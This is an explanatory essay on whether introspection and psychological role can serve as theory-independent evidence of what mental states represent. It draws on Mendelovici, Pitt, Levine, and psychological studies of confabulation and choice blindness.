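# Introspection and psychological role as evidence of what a mind represents

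## What mental content is, and two questions about it

Mental states are often about something. A person can think that grass is green, see a blue cup, want coffee or remember a beach, and each of these states represents something to her. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, a technical term that has little to do with acting on purpose. They call what a state represents its content, so the thought about grass has the content that grass is green.

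Two obvious sources of evidence about what someone represents are introspection and psychological role. Introspection is a way of learning about her current mental states that only she can use. A state's psychological role is the part it plays in her inferences, judgements and behaviour. For example, someone who keeps glancing at the sky and then fetches an umbrella probably believes that it is going to rain. How much such evidence can show depends on whether the question is about the content of a particular state or the nature of content itself.

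### Content, vehicle and attitude

Suppose Nadia has a mental state with the content that there is a blue cup on the table. She might believe this because a friend told her so, want it because she is setting the table for a guest, or see it as she walks into the kitchen. Believing, wanting and seeing are attitudes, which are different stances toward the same content. The attitude affects what counts as going wrong. If the table is bare, her belief is false and her visual experience is inaccurate, but her want is merely unsatisfied. Franz Brentano, whose 1874 work is often credited with bringing intentionality into modern philosophy, had already observed that people affirm or deny something in judgement, love something in love and desire something in desire. Bourget and Mendelovici quote the passage at length in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*.

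The vehicle is whatever inside Nadia carries the content, presumably some pattern of neural activity. The pattern is not blue and does not sit on a table, just as the printed word "blue" need not be in blue ink. Her friend might carry the same content in a somewhat different pattern, and a scientist who had mapped every neuron in Nadia's pattern would still have to find out what it represented. Philosophers often write the name of a vehicle in capitals to distinguish it from its content. For example, HORSE is the internal representation a person uses to think about horses, and its content is horse.

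Content also differs from the thing in the world, if there is one, that a state concerns. Nadia could hallucinate the cup. She could also think that Santa Claus is jolly, or that Pegasus is jolly. A character in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue points out that these would be different thoughts even though neither Santa Claus nor Pegasus exists. So a state can have content even when the thing it concerns doesn't exist.

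### Which content a state has, and what having one consists in

We can ask two questions about the content of Nadia's state. The first is which content it has, and the answer might be that it represents a blue cup on the table rather than a red one. The second is what it is for a state to have content at all, and the answer might mention causal relations or consciousness. Mendelovici (2012) separates these questions in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. A metaphysical theory of mental representation is about what representation really is. Which specific contents people represent, and whether their representations are accurate, are further facts.

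Angela Mendelovici, whose book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) has done most to make the separation explicit, distinguishes between deep nature and superficial character. The deep nature of a content, or of having it, is what it "really" is, "metaphysically speaking", as she puts it in *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects* (2018). A content's superficial character consists of the features that characterise it as the content it is, and by which people tell it from other contents.

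People could tell water from wine for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is H2O. Similarly, a person can know and report that she is thinking that grass is green, and not that snow is white, without knowing what the content *that grass is green* ultimately is or what it is to have that content. Stratman (2021), in a review of *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, lists several proposals about what a content is: an arrangement of worldly objects and properties, a set of possible worlds (roughly, all the ways things could be on which grass is green), or a property of the thinker's own mental state. Philosophers also disagree about whether having a content is a causal relation to the environment, a basic relation to abstract objects, or an intrinsic condition of the subject.

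The parallel with water is imperfect because, on Mendelovici's account, the superficial features of a content characterise it as that very content. Clearness and lack of taste help people recognise water, but another liquid could have both without being water. Superficial features therefore have more weight on Mendelovici's account than the look of a liquid has in chemistry, and a critic can ask whether they deserve it. Pautz, in his review of *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, raises a reply along these lines, that the colour a person experiences might be identical with a physical property of surfaces even though introspection does not make this obvious.

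Still, the two kinds of question bear on each other. Woodward, in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, observes that there is no direct conceptual route from superficial character to deep nature. But rival accounts of deep nature imply different things about which superficial characters people's states have, and these implications can be tested.

### A definition by pointing

People who disagree about the nature of something first need some agreement on what they are discussing. Mendelovici identifies intentionality by pointing to cases. She defines it as the feature that we sometimes "notice introspectively in ourselves" in paradigm cases and feel tempted to describe with words such as "about", "of" or "represent". A theory of intentionality has to explain that feature, whatever it turns out to be. Because the definition says "sometimes", it can include states that have the feature without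 anyone noticing it, just as defining gold by pointing at a ring can include gold that is still underground.

Woodward places this definition between those that contain too little and those that contain too much. "Aboutness" and "directedness" are metaphors that explain little to a newcomer. Definitions in terms of truth, reference or explanatory role are much more informative, but each assumes an answer to a question that should be left open at the start.

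The most tempting definition, that content is whatever makes a state true or false, fits Nadia's belief about the cup but not her want, which is neither true nor false. It would also settle by stipulation part of a dispute about whether sensory experiences have truth conditions in virtue of their conscious features alone. David Papineau denies that they do, as Mendelovici (2023) explains in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*. Defining content by reference leaves out thoughts about Santa Claus, since they refer to nobody. A theorist who defines intentionality by its explanatory role, as whatever feature of beliefs and desires explains behaviour or whatever cognitive scientists mean by "representation", can no longer ask whether that feature is the one people notice in themselves.

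Philosophers disagree even about the structure of content. Bourget has often preferred to define intentionality as a relation that a subject can bear to something whether or not that thing is the case, while Mendelovici denies that intentionality is a relation. They write together and treat their different definitions as a choice of terminology.

Some of Mendelovici's opponents also point to examples. Karen Neander, a leading defender of an opposing theory, opened her book on the subject with the examples of tasting coffee, recalling a white sandy beach and imagining a walk on Mars. Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, start from the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. In *Naturalizing intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget stay neutral between that starting point and introspection, because they think each gives people some understanding of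 at least some cases before they have a theory. Stratman worries that the definition biases the debate, but few other ways of saying what the debate is about assume less.

### Three families of theory

A walker sees a cow in a field on a dark night and mistakes it for a horse. Her representation HORSE is active. What does it represent?

According to tracking theories, a state represents what it detects, carries information about or has the function of indicating. On the crudest version, a representation represents whatever reliably causes it, so HORSE would represent *horse or cow on a dark night*, and a walker who applied HORSE to a cow in the dark would not be mistaken. Nobody defends that version. On Fodor's refinement, HORSE represents *horse* because cows would not cause HORSE unless horses did, but horses would still cause it if cows did not.

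Functional role theories hold that a state has its content because of its causal or inferential relations to other states and, on some versions, to the world. The walker expects the animal to neigh and infers that someone might ride it. This pattern suits horses better than cows, so such a theory would predict the content *horse*. Mendelovici doubts that internal relations alone can pick out a single content, and argues that versions that add relations to the environment face the same problems as tracking theories.

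According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, all content comes, directly or indirectly, from conscious experience, so the walker represents what her conscious state presents to her, whatever caused it. In Mendelovici's version, what that state presents may be sketchier than *horse*, a kind of mental tag, and the full content is what the walker would, on reflection, take herself to have meant.

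The three families usually appear as competitors. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), the phenomenal intentionality theory and one of its rivals could both be true if consciousness itself consists in tracking or in functional role.

### Why the evidence has to be independent

The crude causal theory seems to get the walker's case wrong. But a defender could accept that HORSE represents *horse or cow on a dark night*, since that is what reliably causes it, and reply that anyone who disagrees is relying on an intuition that the theory gives us reason to drop. Mendelovici considered a general version of this reply in 2012. Whenever a critic describes a state that seems to represent one thing while tracking another, the tracking theorist can say that it represents whatever it tracks. The other families of theory could do the same with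 the contents they favour, and then no counterexample could count against any of them.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, roughly, a mental state represents the condition that had to hold for the systems using it to do what natural selection favoured them for doing. Paul Pietroski tested this theory with an imaginary species, the kimus, whose only predators, the snorfs, cannot climb hills. A mutation gives one kimu an internal state that red light triggers. Red light shines from a hilltop every morning, kimus who like it climb up and escape the snorfs, and the trait spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents something to do with the absence of snorfs. Pietroski thought this was plainly wrong. In his view, the state might represent red light, redness or something nice, but surely nothing about snorfs. Millikan accepted the implication. Mendelovici (2016) remarks in *Why tracking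 theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* that if this case is not evidence against the theory, it is hard to see what would be.

Marc Artiga gives a subtler form of the reply. Mendelovici had objected that tracking theories leave no proper room for states that misrepresent things in the same way every time while remaining useful and stable across generations. In *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, Artiga answered that the cases Millikan's kind of theory excludes are not objectionable, and that their exclusion is only another way of stating the theory. Mendelovici responds with a toy example. Suppose someone holds the I'm Psychic Theory, on which she imagines something if and only if it is true. It follows that if she imagines rain tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow. When challenged, she replies that on her theory "I imagine rain tomorrow" is equivalent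 to "it will rain tomorrow", so her claim amounts to "if it will rain, it will rain", which no one can deny. Her claim looks harmless only because the substitution assumes the theory in question.

Artiga still has a point. An objection that only restates what a theory implies and calls it absurd will not persuade anyone who holds the theory. The critic needs evidence about what the state represents that the theory's defender also has reason to accept. Such evidence is theory-independent, meaning that it bears on which contents a subject represents without presupposing an account of what content is.

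Tracking theorists need evidence of what a mind represents that is independent of their theories, as much as their critics do. Many tracking relations can hold at once between a brain and its surroundings. Unless the theorists can identify a shared target in some other way, one who favours evolutionary function and one who favours present causes are describing different relations, and don't disagree. They may share less of a target than they suppose. *Two Notions of Mental Representation* (Kriegel 2013) distinguishes an objective from a subjective notion, and argues that tracking theories at least need supplementing to account for the subjective one. In practice, tracking theorists already rely on independent evidence. They have tried for decades to avoid the result that HORSE represents *horse or cow on a dark night*, which would be wasted effort if theory alone could settle what HORSE represents.

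It is harder to say which evidence is neutral. Neander looked for a neutral test in the information-processing explanations of cognitive science, and drew general principles from the explanation of how toads catch prey. One is that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to whatever it represents. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, reply that this principle is already close to a causal theory of content, and that people who reject such theories have no reason to accept it. The principle may well suit what cognitive scientists call representation, but part of the dispute is whether that is the same thing as the feature in Neander's opening examples.

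They themselves propose using introspection and psychological role as evidence. A person can tell by introspection that she is thinking about a white sandy beach and not about the inside of a volcano, and someone who sees a ripe tomato tends to form beliefs about a tomato and act accordingly. Neither observation requires a view about what content is. Millikan and Artiga deny that introspection gives any special access to what a state represents, so it is useful to have psychological role as a second source. Mendelovici does not claim that the evidence is infallible or that it covers every state, and she allows that theory might have to settle some cases.

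## What introspection can show about content

If someone asks Nadia what she is thinking about, she can usually answer at once. She might say she was wondering whether the blue cup is clean. Her answer is evidence of what her mental state represents. How good that evidence is depends partly on how she arrived at the answer, and philosophers disagree about how she did.

Philosophers mostly agree on two minimum conditions for introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), few would call a process introspective if it worked in the same way on other people's minds, or if it detected mental states from more than a moment or so earlier. Nadia isn't introspecting when she sees in a mirror that she looks angry, because she could learn of her friend's anger in the same way. Nor is she introspecting when she recalls what she thought about on yesterday's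 walk.

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection more broadly, as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour on the spot. This includes methods that work equally well on other people. The broader definition makes accounts easier to compare, but someone who adopts it can no longer assume that introspection gives a subject evidence about herself that nobody else could get.

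### How introspection might work

One family of accounts treats introspection as inner monitoring. David Armstrong called it a "self-scanning process in the brain", and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later described how this might work. They picture a belief as a representation in a "belief box" and a desire as one in a "desire box". If a woman wants her father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday, then on their account a monitoring mechanism copies the representation from her desire box, puts "I desire that" in front of it and places the result in her belief box. She then believes that she wants him to make the trip.

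Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism copies a representation's content without having to work out what the representation is about. Its reports should therefore normally have the content right, and are more likely to be wrong about the attitude. Alvin Goldman objected that Nichols and Stich do not explain how so simple a mechanism could tell a desire from a belief, or a strong desire from a weak one. On his own account, people use attention to sort states into types and judge their strength, but copy specific contents into the report because there are far too many to have a category each. Visual experiences must first be translated into the format of belief, which could lose detail. Monitoring is also a causal process, so a stroke could disrupt it, and its reliability has to be tested by experiment.

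Other philosophers think that people learn what is in their minds by looking at the world. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the prospects for war, not your own mind. Alex Byrne turned this observation into the rule "if P, believe that you believe that P". An ordinary rule, such as "if the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door", will mislead a person who follows it when the bell is faulty. Byrne's rule is much safer, because anyone who has concluded that P already believes it, and so is right about having the belief even if P is false.

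Fred Dretske gave a similar account of perception. Just as someone can hear that the post has come by hearing the dog bark, Nadia can learn that she is having an experience of a blue cup by attending to the cup and its colour. Her conclusion that she represents a blue cup is correct even if she is hallucinating. On accounts like these, a report of content draws on the same abilities as a description of the scene, so it should be about as detailed. It will reveal little about any features the experience has besides what it represents. Ned Block and others doubt that introspection is this limited. They point out that people can attend to blurriness, or to the lights they see when they press on their eyes, and these seem to belong to the experience.

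It is less clear how looking outward could reveal a thought that the thinker does not endorse. Someone who idly entertains the thought that snow is purple hasn't concluded that it is, so the rule for belief does not apply. Byrne has extended his approach to thinking, seeing, intending and wanting, but David Pitt argues that no plausible extension will cover knowledge of what one's thoughts are about.

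Peter Carruthers denies that people have any special access to their own judgements and wants. He argues that they interpret themselves much as they interpret others, but with more evidence, because they can introspect their own inner speech, images and perceptions. Alison Gopnik had earlier defended a related view with evidence that children begin to attribute false beliefs to themselves, even ones they held moments before, no sooner than they attribute them to other people. On the other side, Nichols and Stich argue that autistic people who do badly at working out what others falsely believe can still describe their own mental states in autobiographies. Researchers disagree about how to interpret both findings.

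If Carruthers is right, Nadia's report that she sees a blue cup can be trusted, but her report that she has judged the cup to be clean is a hypothesis about herself. She could be wrong about the content of her mental state as well as about whether it is a judgement. Introspection and psychological role would then be less independent than they seem, because people would be inferring their own judgements partly from the roles those judgements play.

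All of these processes might occur in the same person. Eric Schwitzgebel compares introspecting to taking in a poster at a conference, which people do with whatever resources suit the occasion rather than with a dedicated faculty. If he is right, the reliability of introspection will vary with the question it is used to answer.

### Pitt's argument from knowing what one thinks

Pitt (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, started from the ease with which people say what they are thinking and drew a conclusion about the character of thought. By knowing something "immediately" he means knowing it consciously, by introspection and without inference. The argument has two premises:

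1. People can immediately identify their conscious thoughts as they occur.
2. They could not do this unless each type of conscious thought had an experiential character that is proprietary, distinctive and individuative.
3. So each type of conscious thought has such a character.

A proprietary character is one that only thoughts have, not images, feelings or any other kind of mental state. A distinctive character differs from that of every other type of thought. An individuative character makes a thought the thought it is. Pitt therefore holds that there is something it is like to think that snow is cold, and that it differs from what it is like to think that three is prime. On his view, this experience is neither a mental picture of snow nor the sound of the words in one's head.

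Pitt supports the second premise with a distinction Dretske drew about vision. A person simply sees a dog if she picks it out visually from its surroundings, whether or not she knows what it is. To see *that* it is a dog, she must also believe, because of how it looks, that it is one. Pitt thinks identifying a thought works the same way. The thinker must first pick the thought out from whatever else is in her mind, which she can do only if it appears to her in some way.

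A green apple can look brown in odd lighting, and someone who knows about the lighting can tell from its looking brown that it is green. A pain, however, must feel painful to be a pain. Pitt infers that the character by which a thinker recognises a thought must be what makes it that thought. A reader could accept that thoughts have a distinctive character without accepting this inference about the fundamental nature of content.

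Pitt's first premise allows that people can be wrong about their thoughts and can fail to notice some of them. Some philosophers still reject it. They reason that if the content of a thought about water depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, she would have to investigate those surroundings to know what she was thinking. Pitt replies that most philosophers who accept this dependence deny that she would have to do so. Tyler Burge, for example, points out that a person who judges that she is thinking that water is wet thereby thinks that water is wet, so her judgement is true.

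Pitt also argues that people's knowledge of what they are thinking could not all come from inference. To know by introspection that she had inferred what she was thinking, a thinker would have to identify the thoughts in that inference, which would take further inferences, and so on without end. Perhaps she only has to draw the inference, without knowing that she has. Pitt answers that introspection would then give her nothing on which to base her knowledge of what she is thinking. Someone who agrees with Carruthers can accept that, since he holds that introspection of one's own judgements is only rapid interpretation.

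Most objections are to the second premise. A monitoring mechanism of the kind that Nichols and Stich describe would give people true beliefs about their thoughts, quickly and without inference, even if thoughts had no experiential character. Pitt thinks that such beliefs would not be enough to identify a thought. Similarly, if a dog in front of you causes you to think "this animal is a dog", you have not seen that it is a dog unless you recognised it by its look. Sara Worley's simpler alternative is that someone who thinks it is Wednesday and someone who thinks it is Thursday are aware of different contents, with no further difference in what the two thoughts are like. Pitt finds this no more credible than perceiving colours without any qualities appearing in the experience or the object. But Worley is suggesting that thought differs from colour perception in this respect, so the comparison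 will not persuade her.

Joseph Levine developed the most detailed reply. He distinguishes implicit from explicit knowledge of one's thoughts. A person knows a thought implicitly just by thinking it with understanding, and explicitly by forming a further thought, such as "I believe that San Francisco is a beautiful city", through a reliable process. Levine holds that these two kinds of knowledge account for everything people know about what they are thinking, and that neither requires thoughts to have an experiential character of their own. According to *Levine on the Phenomenology of Thought*, an account of a talk he gave, he also considers Pitt's argument question-begging because it assumes that people are acquainted with their thoughts in something like the way they are acquainted with pains.

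Pitt (2011), in *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*, answers that if a representation's meaning lies in its relations to other things, a person cannot learn what it means merely by having it, just as she cannot learn what a sentence in a language she doesn't know means by writing it down. A second representation that gives the meaning of the first helps only if she understands the second. Pitt also points out that people can browse through their own minds. Someone may notice a song that has been in her head all day, then a ringing in her ears, then a thought, and may choose whether to form a belief about any of them. A mechanism that produces beliefs automatically would not explain this.

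*On the Self-Knowledge Argument for Cognitive Phenomenology* fairly objects to the point about browsing. Pitt presupposes that people judge what they are thinking by recognising an experience, as they recognise a smell, and many of his opponents deny this. The worry about regress is harder to dismiss, though Levine's defenders could say that understanding a representation means being able to use it properly and does not require knowing any fact about it.

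The dispute between Pitt and Levine does little to weaken introspective evidence of content. Pitt remarks that they seem to agree that people have introspective knowledge of their conscious states, but differ over how beliefs about those states come about. Whichever of them is right, a theorist who wants to know whether Nadia is thinking about snow or prime numbers can ask her.

### Reports of content and reports of causes

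Psychologists have done much to damage the reputation of introspection, but most of their best-known experiments test claims about causes rather than reports of content. "I was thinking about the beach" is a report of content. "I was thinking about the beach because the radio mentioned Spain" adds a claim about a cause, and a person could be right about the thought but wrong about what caused it.

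In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings on a table and said which was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but did not mention position when they explained their choice. When the experimenters suggested that position had mattered, the shoppers denied it.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked people to rate an applicant for a job. Some of the raters expected to meet the applicant, which had a large effect on how flexible they thought the applicant was, but they denied that it had any effect. They also said that learning that the applicant had knocked over a cup of coffee had affected how sympathetic they found the applicant, when it had not. People who only guessed what would influence such ratings gave much the same answers as the raters. Nisbett concluded that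 the raters had no special access to the causes of their judgements and were relying on the same everyday theories as the people who guessed.

Ben Newell and David Shanks, among others, have criticised the methods behind this research. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that psychologists and philosophers now tend to accept that people know less about the causes of their judgements than they suppose. That conclusion is limited to causes, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves wrote that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty".

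Carruthers thinks that people can be wrong about what they thought as well as about what caused their choice. If a shopper made up the explanation "I thought this pair was softest" to answer the question, she may never have thought so. This is a good reason to be careful with reports of content that people give as explanations. However, the stocking experiment does not show that the shopper lacked the thought. The position of the stockings may have made the pair on the right seem softest to her, in which case she would be right about what she thought and ignorant only of why she thought it.

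Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. He showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right half. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left. The patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This explanation was an invention, but he was correct about which pictures he had chosen.

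Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's paper, though perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, had led to no experimental programme. They had devised a new kind of experiment to remedy this. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then asked for the reasons while the participant looked at the chosen photograph. On a few of these, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

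Participants noticed only 28% of the switches, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, and in 13% of those cases they mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. One man who had chosen a dark-haired woman said that he had chosen the woman in front of him "because I love blondes". The explanations that followed a switch did not differ noticeably from ordinary ones in emotion, detail or confidence. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed that participants were not just too polite to mention that something odd had happened. In a similar later experiment, people tasted or smelled two products, and they missed at least half of the switches even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

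The man who loved blondes was looking at a blonde, and nothing suggests that he misreported what he saw. He was wrong about which photograph he had picked a few seconds earlier, and why. So choice blindness casts doubt on people's explanations and memories of their choices, but little on their reports of current experience. It also casts doubt on reports of past mental content, because people may reconstruct it after even a few seconds. If the experimenter had asked him what he thought when he first saw the two faces, he might well have based his answer on the photograph in his hand.

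Reports of what passes through the mind have held up better when researchers could check them against other evidence. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon collected studies in which people thought aloud while solving problems or described their thoughts straight afterwards, and found that the reports fitted their eye movements and response times. In one of these studies, by Hamilton and Sanford, response times supported people's reports of what they had thought while judging whether pairs of letters such as MO or RP were in alphabetical order. When people said afterwards that they had just known the answer, their responses were fast however far apart the letters were. At other times they said that they had run through a series such as L, M, N, O, and the longer the series they reported, the longer they had taken.

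Other evidence is less encouraging. John Flavell and colleagues found that young children make gross mistakes even about what they are thinking at the moment, and adults are not especially good at noticing that their minds have wandered.

### Does seeing a pine represent it as a pine?

When someone looks at a pine, her experience presumably represents some colours and shapes. Philosophers dispute whether it also represents the tree as a pine. Perhaps vision supplies only a green, spiky, upright shape, and she then judges that it is a pine. Asking her will not help much, because "I see a pine" could express either her experience or her judgement.

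The philosopher Susanna Siegel proposed comparing two experiences instead of inspecting one. Suppose a woman who can't tell pines from other trees takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed wood. At first someone has to point them out to her. After some weeks she can spot them at a glance, and they stand out from the trees around them. If she looks at the same pine in the same light on her first day and again a month later, what it is like for her to look at it will plausibly have changed.

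Siegel argues that the best explanation of this change in the woman's overall experience is that her visual experience has changed, rather than some thought or feeling that accompanies it. Siegel then argues that a change of this sort in visual experience is a change in what the experience represents, and that the most plausible new content is that the tree is a pine, or at least that it belongs to that kind.

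The method requires introspection to reveal only that the two experiences differ. The rest is inference, and each inference has a rival. Perhaps the tree now gives her a feeling of familiarity, and her visual experience is unchanged. Or perhaps she has learned to attend to the needles and the arrangement of the branches, so that her experience represents more about the tree's shape but still nothing about its kind. Siegel argues that the difference is not merely a new belief. If someone told the woman that the whole wood was a hologram, she would stop believing that she was looking at pines, but the trees could still look exactly the same to her. This counts against the belief explanation but not against the other two, because the feeling of familiarity and the better grasp of shape could both remain after she was told.

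Other comparisons run into similar trouble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* notes that philosophers tend to agree that an expert on birds and a novice can have different experiences of the same bird, but disagree about how the expert's knowledge makes the difference. Similarly, the sentence "visiting relatives can be boring" can be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them, and hearing it one way feels different from hearing it the other way. In the talk described in *Levine on the Phenomenology of Thought*, Levine accepted this difference but argued that it shows only that there are two ways of hearing the sentence, and that the thought need not have any character of its own apart from the hearing.

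However carefully someone introspects, she may be unable to tell whether the pine is part of the content of her visual experience. A post on the Brains blog, *Cognitive Phenomenology*, compares such disputes to an argument between two people about what is inside an opaque box when they can only look at the outside. Their eyesight may be good, but looking can't show them what is in the box. Similarly, introspection may not reveal whether a content belongs to an experience or to the judgement that comes with it.

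### How far to trust introspection

Schwitzgebel draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from disagreements like this one. In a 2008 paper that the *Cognitive Phenomenology* post quotes, he called the introspection of current conscious experience "faulty, untrustworthy, and misleading", meaning that it often goes wrong, not just that it could. He and others, including Daniel Dennett, argue that most people are badly mistaken about their peripheral vision. People tend to think that they see a broad stretch of the scene clearly, but these critics say that their experience is clear only in a region one or two degrees across, which moves rapidly with the eyes. Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether people feel their feet in their shoes constantly or only when they attend to them. Some of them must be wrong, unless their experiences differ a great deal.

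The early history of psychology partly supports this pessimism. Wilhelm Wundt is said to have rejected reports from anyone who had made fewer than 50,000 practice observations, and Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. Their trained observers still could not settle whether people can think without images. But the same tradition also used introspection to establish how finely people can distinguish one sensation from another, and how colour experiences vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and those results have lasted.

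Tim Bayne and Maja Spener take a more moderate view of disagreement. As the *Cognitive Phenomenology* post explains, they distinguish four reasons why two people who introspect might disagree. The two may have different experiences, use words such as "experience" differently, or let their theories influence their reports. Introspection may also be unable to answer the question. None of these makes introspection unreliable about what it does reveal, although people often cannot tell when a theory is influencing their reports.

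The fourth explanation seems to account for much of the pine case. People who disagree about whether vision represents pines can still agree that the tree looks different to the experienced woodcutter. The post lists other claims that opponents in a neighbouring debate tend to accept, such as that a person can immediately tell whether she is consciously thinking that three is prime. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" also sounds different to someone who hears it as a sentence (about dogs whom other dogs follow around) than to someone who hears it as a list. To reject introspective evidence altogether, a sceptic would need to find persistent disagreement about claims like these.

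We need a principle for sorting accurate introspective reports from inaccurate ones, but it is hard to check introspection against anything else. In most cases, for example, no measurement could show that a person who says she is in pain is wrong. Goldman called this the problem of calibration, by analogy with scientific instruments. Solving it means finding the conditions in which introspection works and the kinds of description it gets right.

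In *Calibrating Introspection*, Spener (2015) proposes that it is rational to accept a range of introspective judgements when their being correct helps to explain some ability that relies on introspection. The proposal is modelled on how we treat perception. When someone regularly finds her way home, we explain her ability partly by supposing that she sees the corner where she must turn and the place where she has to cross. A hallucination might get her home once, by luck, but it could not explain an ability that she exercises repeatedly. The ability need not succeed every time, as roadworks can keep a person with excellent eyesight from getting home. Experimental findings can also lead us to revise our view of whether the judgements should be accepted.

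In an eye test, for example, the patient says which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper, the optician changes the lenses accordingly, and the patient usually ends up with glasses that suit her. This success would be hard to explain if patients had no idea how the letters looked to them. Similar evidence seems to support people's reports of what they are thinking. People notice when what they have just said is not what they were thinking, and correct it, and they can pick up a line of thought after an interruption. These abilities would be puzzling if people did not generally know, at least roughly, what they were thinking about.

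These abilities also require only rough knowledge of one's own mind. To correct a slip of the tongue, Nadia has to know that she was thinking of the cup and not the saucer. She doesn't have to know whether her thought represented the cup as a cup or as a drinking vessel of a certain shape, and her ability to correct herself is no evidence that she could tell. Similarly, the woodcutter needs to recognise pines, but it makes no difference to her work whether the recognition happens in her vision or in her judgement. Unless some other ability depends on telling these apart, Spener's test gives us no reason to trust even a sincere report from her about which it is.

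## What inference and behaviour can show about content

If Nadia says she sees a blue cup, a psychologist can check her report without asking for another. If she does see the thing as a cup, she will usually expect it to hold coffee, and she will treat it as the same thing after a friend turns its handle away from her. If it is really a flat piece of painted card, she will reach for it in the wrong way and be surprised by how thin it is.

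The parts of a state's psychological role that serve as evidence of its content are the inferences the subject finds natural, the errors she makes, what she treats as the same or different, and what surprises her. Other people can observe these things and use them to check her introspection. They can also use them to study infants and animals, who cannot report what they represent, and states that people do not know they are in, such as those that psychologists produce by unconscious priming. Using the role as evidence does not require accepting the functional role theory, on which a state has its content because of its role, since a role can indicate content without determining it.

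### A heavy dictionary in a dark room

Mendelovici gives the example of looking for a dictionary in the dark. A person who knows how heavy the dictionary feels can find it by picking up one book after another. People can also tell different materials apart by lifting them. Yet someone who does this well may wrongly infer, from how heavy the dictionary is, that it would be hard to lift on the moon, where it would weigh about a sixth of what it weighs on Earth.

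Mendelovici explains both the success and the mistake by supposing that the person's experience represents the dictionary as heavy in itself, an intrinsic property that the book would keep wherever it went. But the experience responds to the Earth's pull on the book, which is a relation between the two. Because the experience responds in the same way every time, the person can use it to find the book again, even though it misrepresents the book. Her inference about the moon is also sensible given its false starting point, since a book that was heavy in itself should be hard to lift anywhere.

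Her success in the dark room shows that her experience responds consistently to something about the book, but it doesn't show how her experience represents the book. She could identify the dictionary just as well using bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high. Her mistake is more informative because only some contents would lead her to make it.

The mistake alone does not show that the book lacks the property she represents. A book keeps its mass on the moon, so a critic could say that her experience accurately represents mass and that she is wrong only about the physics of lifting. Further behaviour might help decide between these accounts. Mass makes a book hard to shake as well as to lift, and it would still be hard to shake on the moon. Someone whose experience represented mass might expect this, while someone who represented the book simply as heavy in itself might have no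 expectation about it.

### Comparing hypotheses about content

The reasoning about the dictionary follows a general rule for weighing evidence. Take two hypotheses: that the person's experience represents an intrinsic heaviness, and that it represents a relation to the Earth. An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the strength of the support depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

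odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation on the intrinsic hypothesis ÷ its probability on the relational hypothesis)

Suppose the probability of inferring that the book will be hard to lift on the moon is 0.8 for someone who represents an intrinsic heaviness and 0.2 for someone who represents a relation to the Earth. If she makes the inference, the odds in favour of the intrinsic hypothesis increase fourfold, so a psychologist who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the intrinsic one a probability of 0.8. Now suppose the probability that she finds the dictionary in the dark is 0.95 on either hypothesis. Finding it does not change the odds, however often she does it.

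A person's inferences depend on her other beliefs as well as on the content of her experience. Someone might represent the book's heaviness as a relation to the Earth and wrongly believe that the moon would pull on it just as strongly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of those who represent a relation have this false belief, and that they make the mistaken inference with probability 0.8. The probability of the inference under the relational hypothesis then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and observing it increases the odds by a factor of only 1.6. To get stronger evidence, the psychologist could test people who know about lunar gravity and time their answers. If the book feels heavy in itself, they may need a moment to overrule the feeling.

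Nobody seems to have settled whether Mendelovici's explanation is right for heaviness. She calls this an open empirical question, and uses the example only to argue that a theory of content should not rule out such explanations in advance.

### Frege's test and Mrs T

A standard test for whether two thoughts differ in content comes from an example discussed by Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic. The thoughts differ if a rational person who understands both can accept one while doubting the other. For example, someone may accept that Hesperus, the evening star, is a planet but doubt that Phosphorus, the morning star, is one. Both are Venus, but she has not reasoned badly, since it took astronomy to discover that they are the same.

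If a rational person accepts one thought while doubting another, that is evidence that the thoughts differ in content, because it would be very odd to do this if their contents were the same. But always accepting two thoughts together does not show that they have the same content. A person may accept that a figure has three sides whenever she accepts that it has three angles, but these are still different thoughts.

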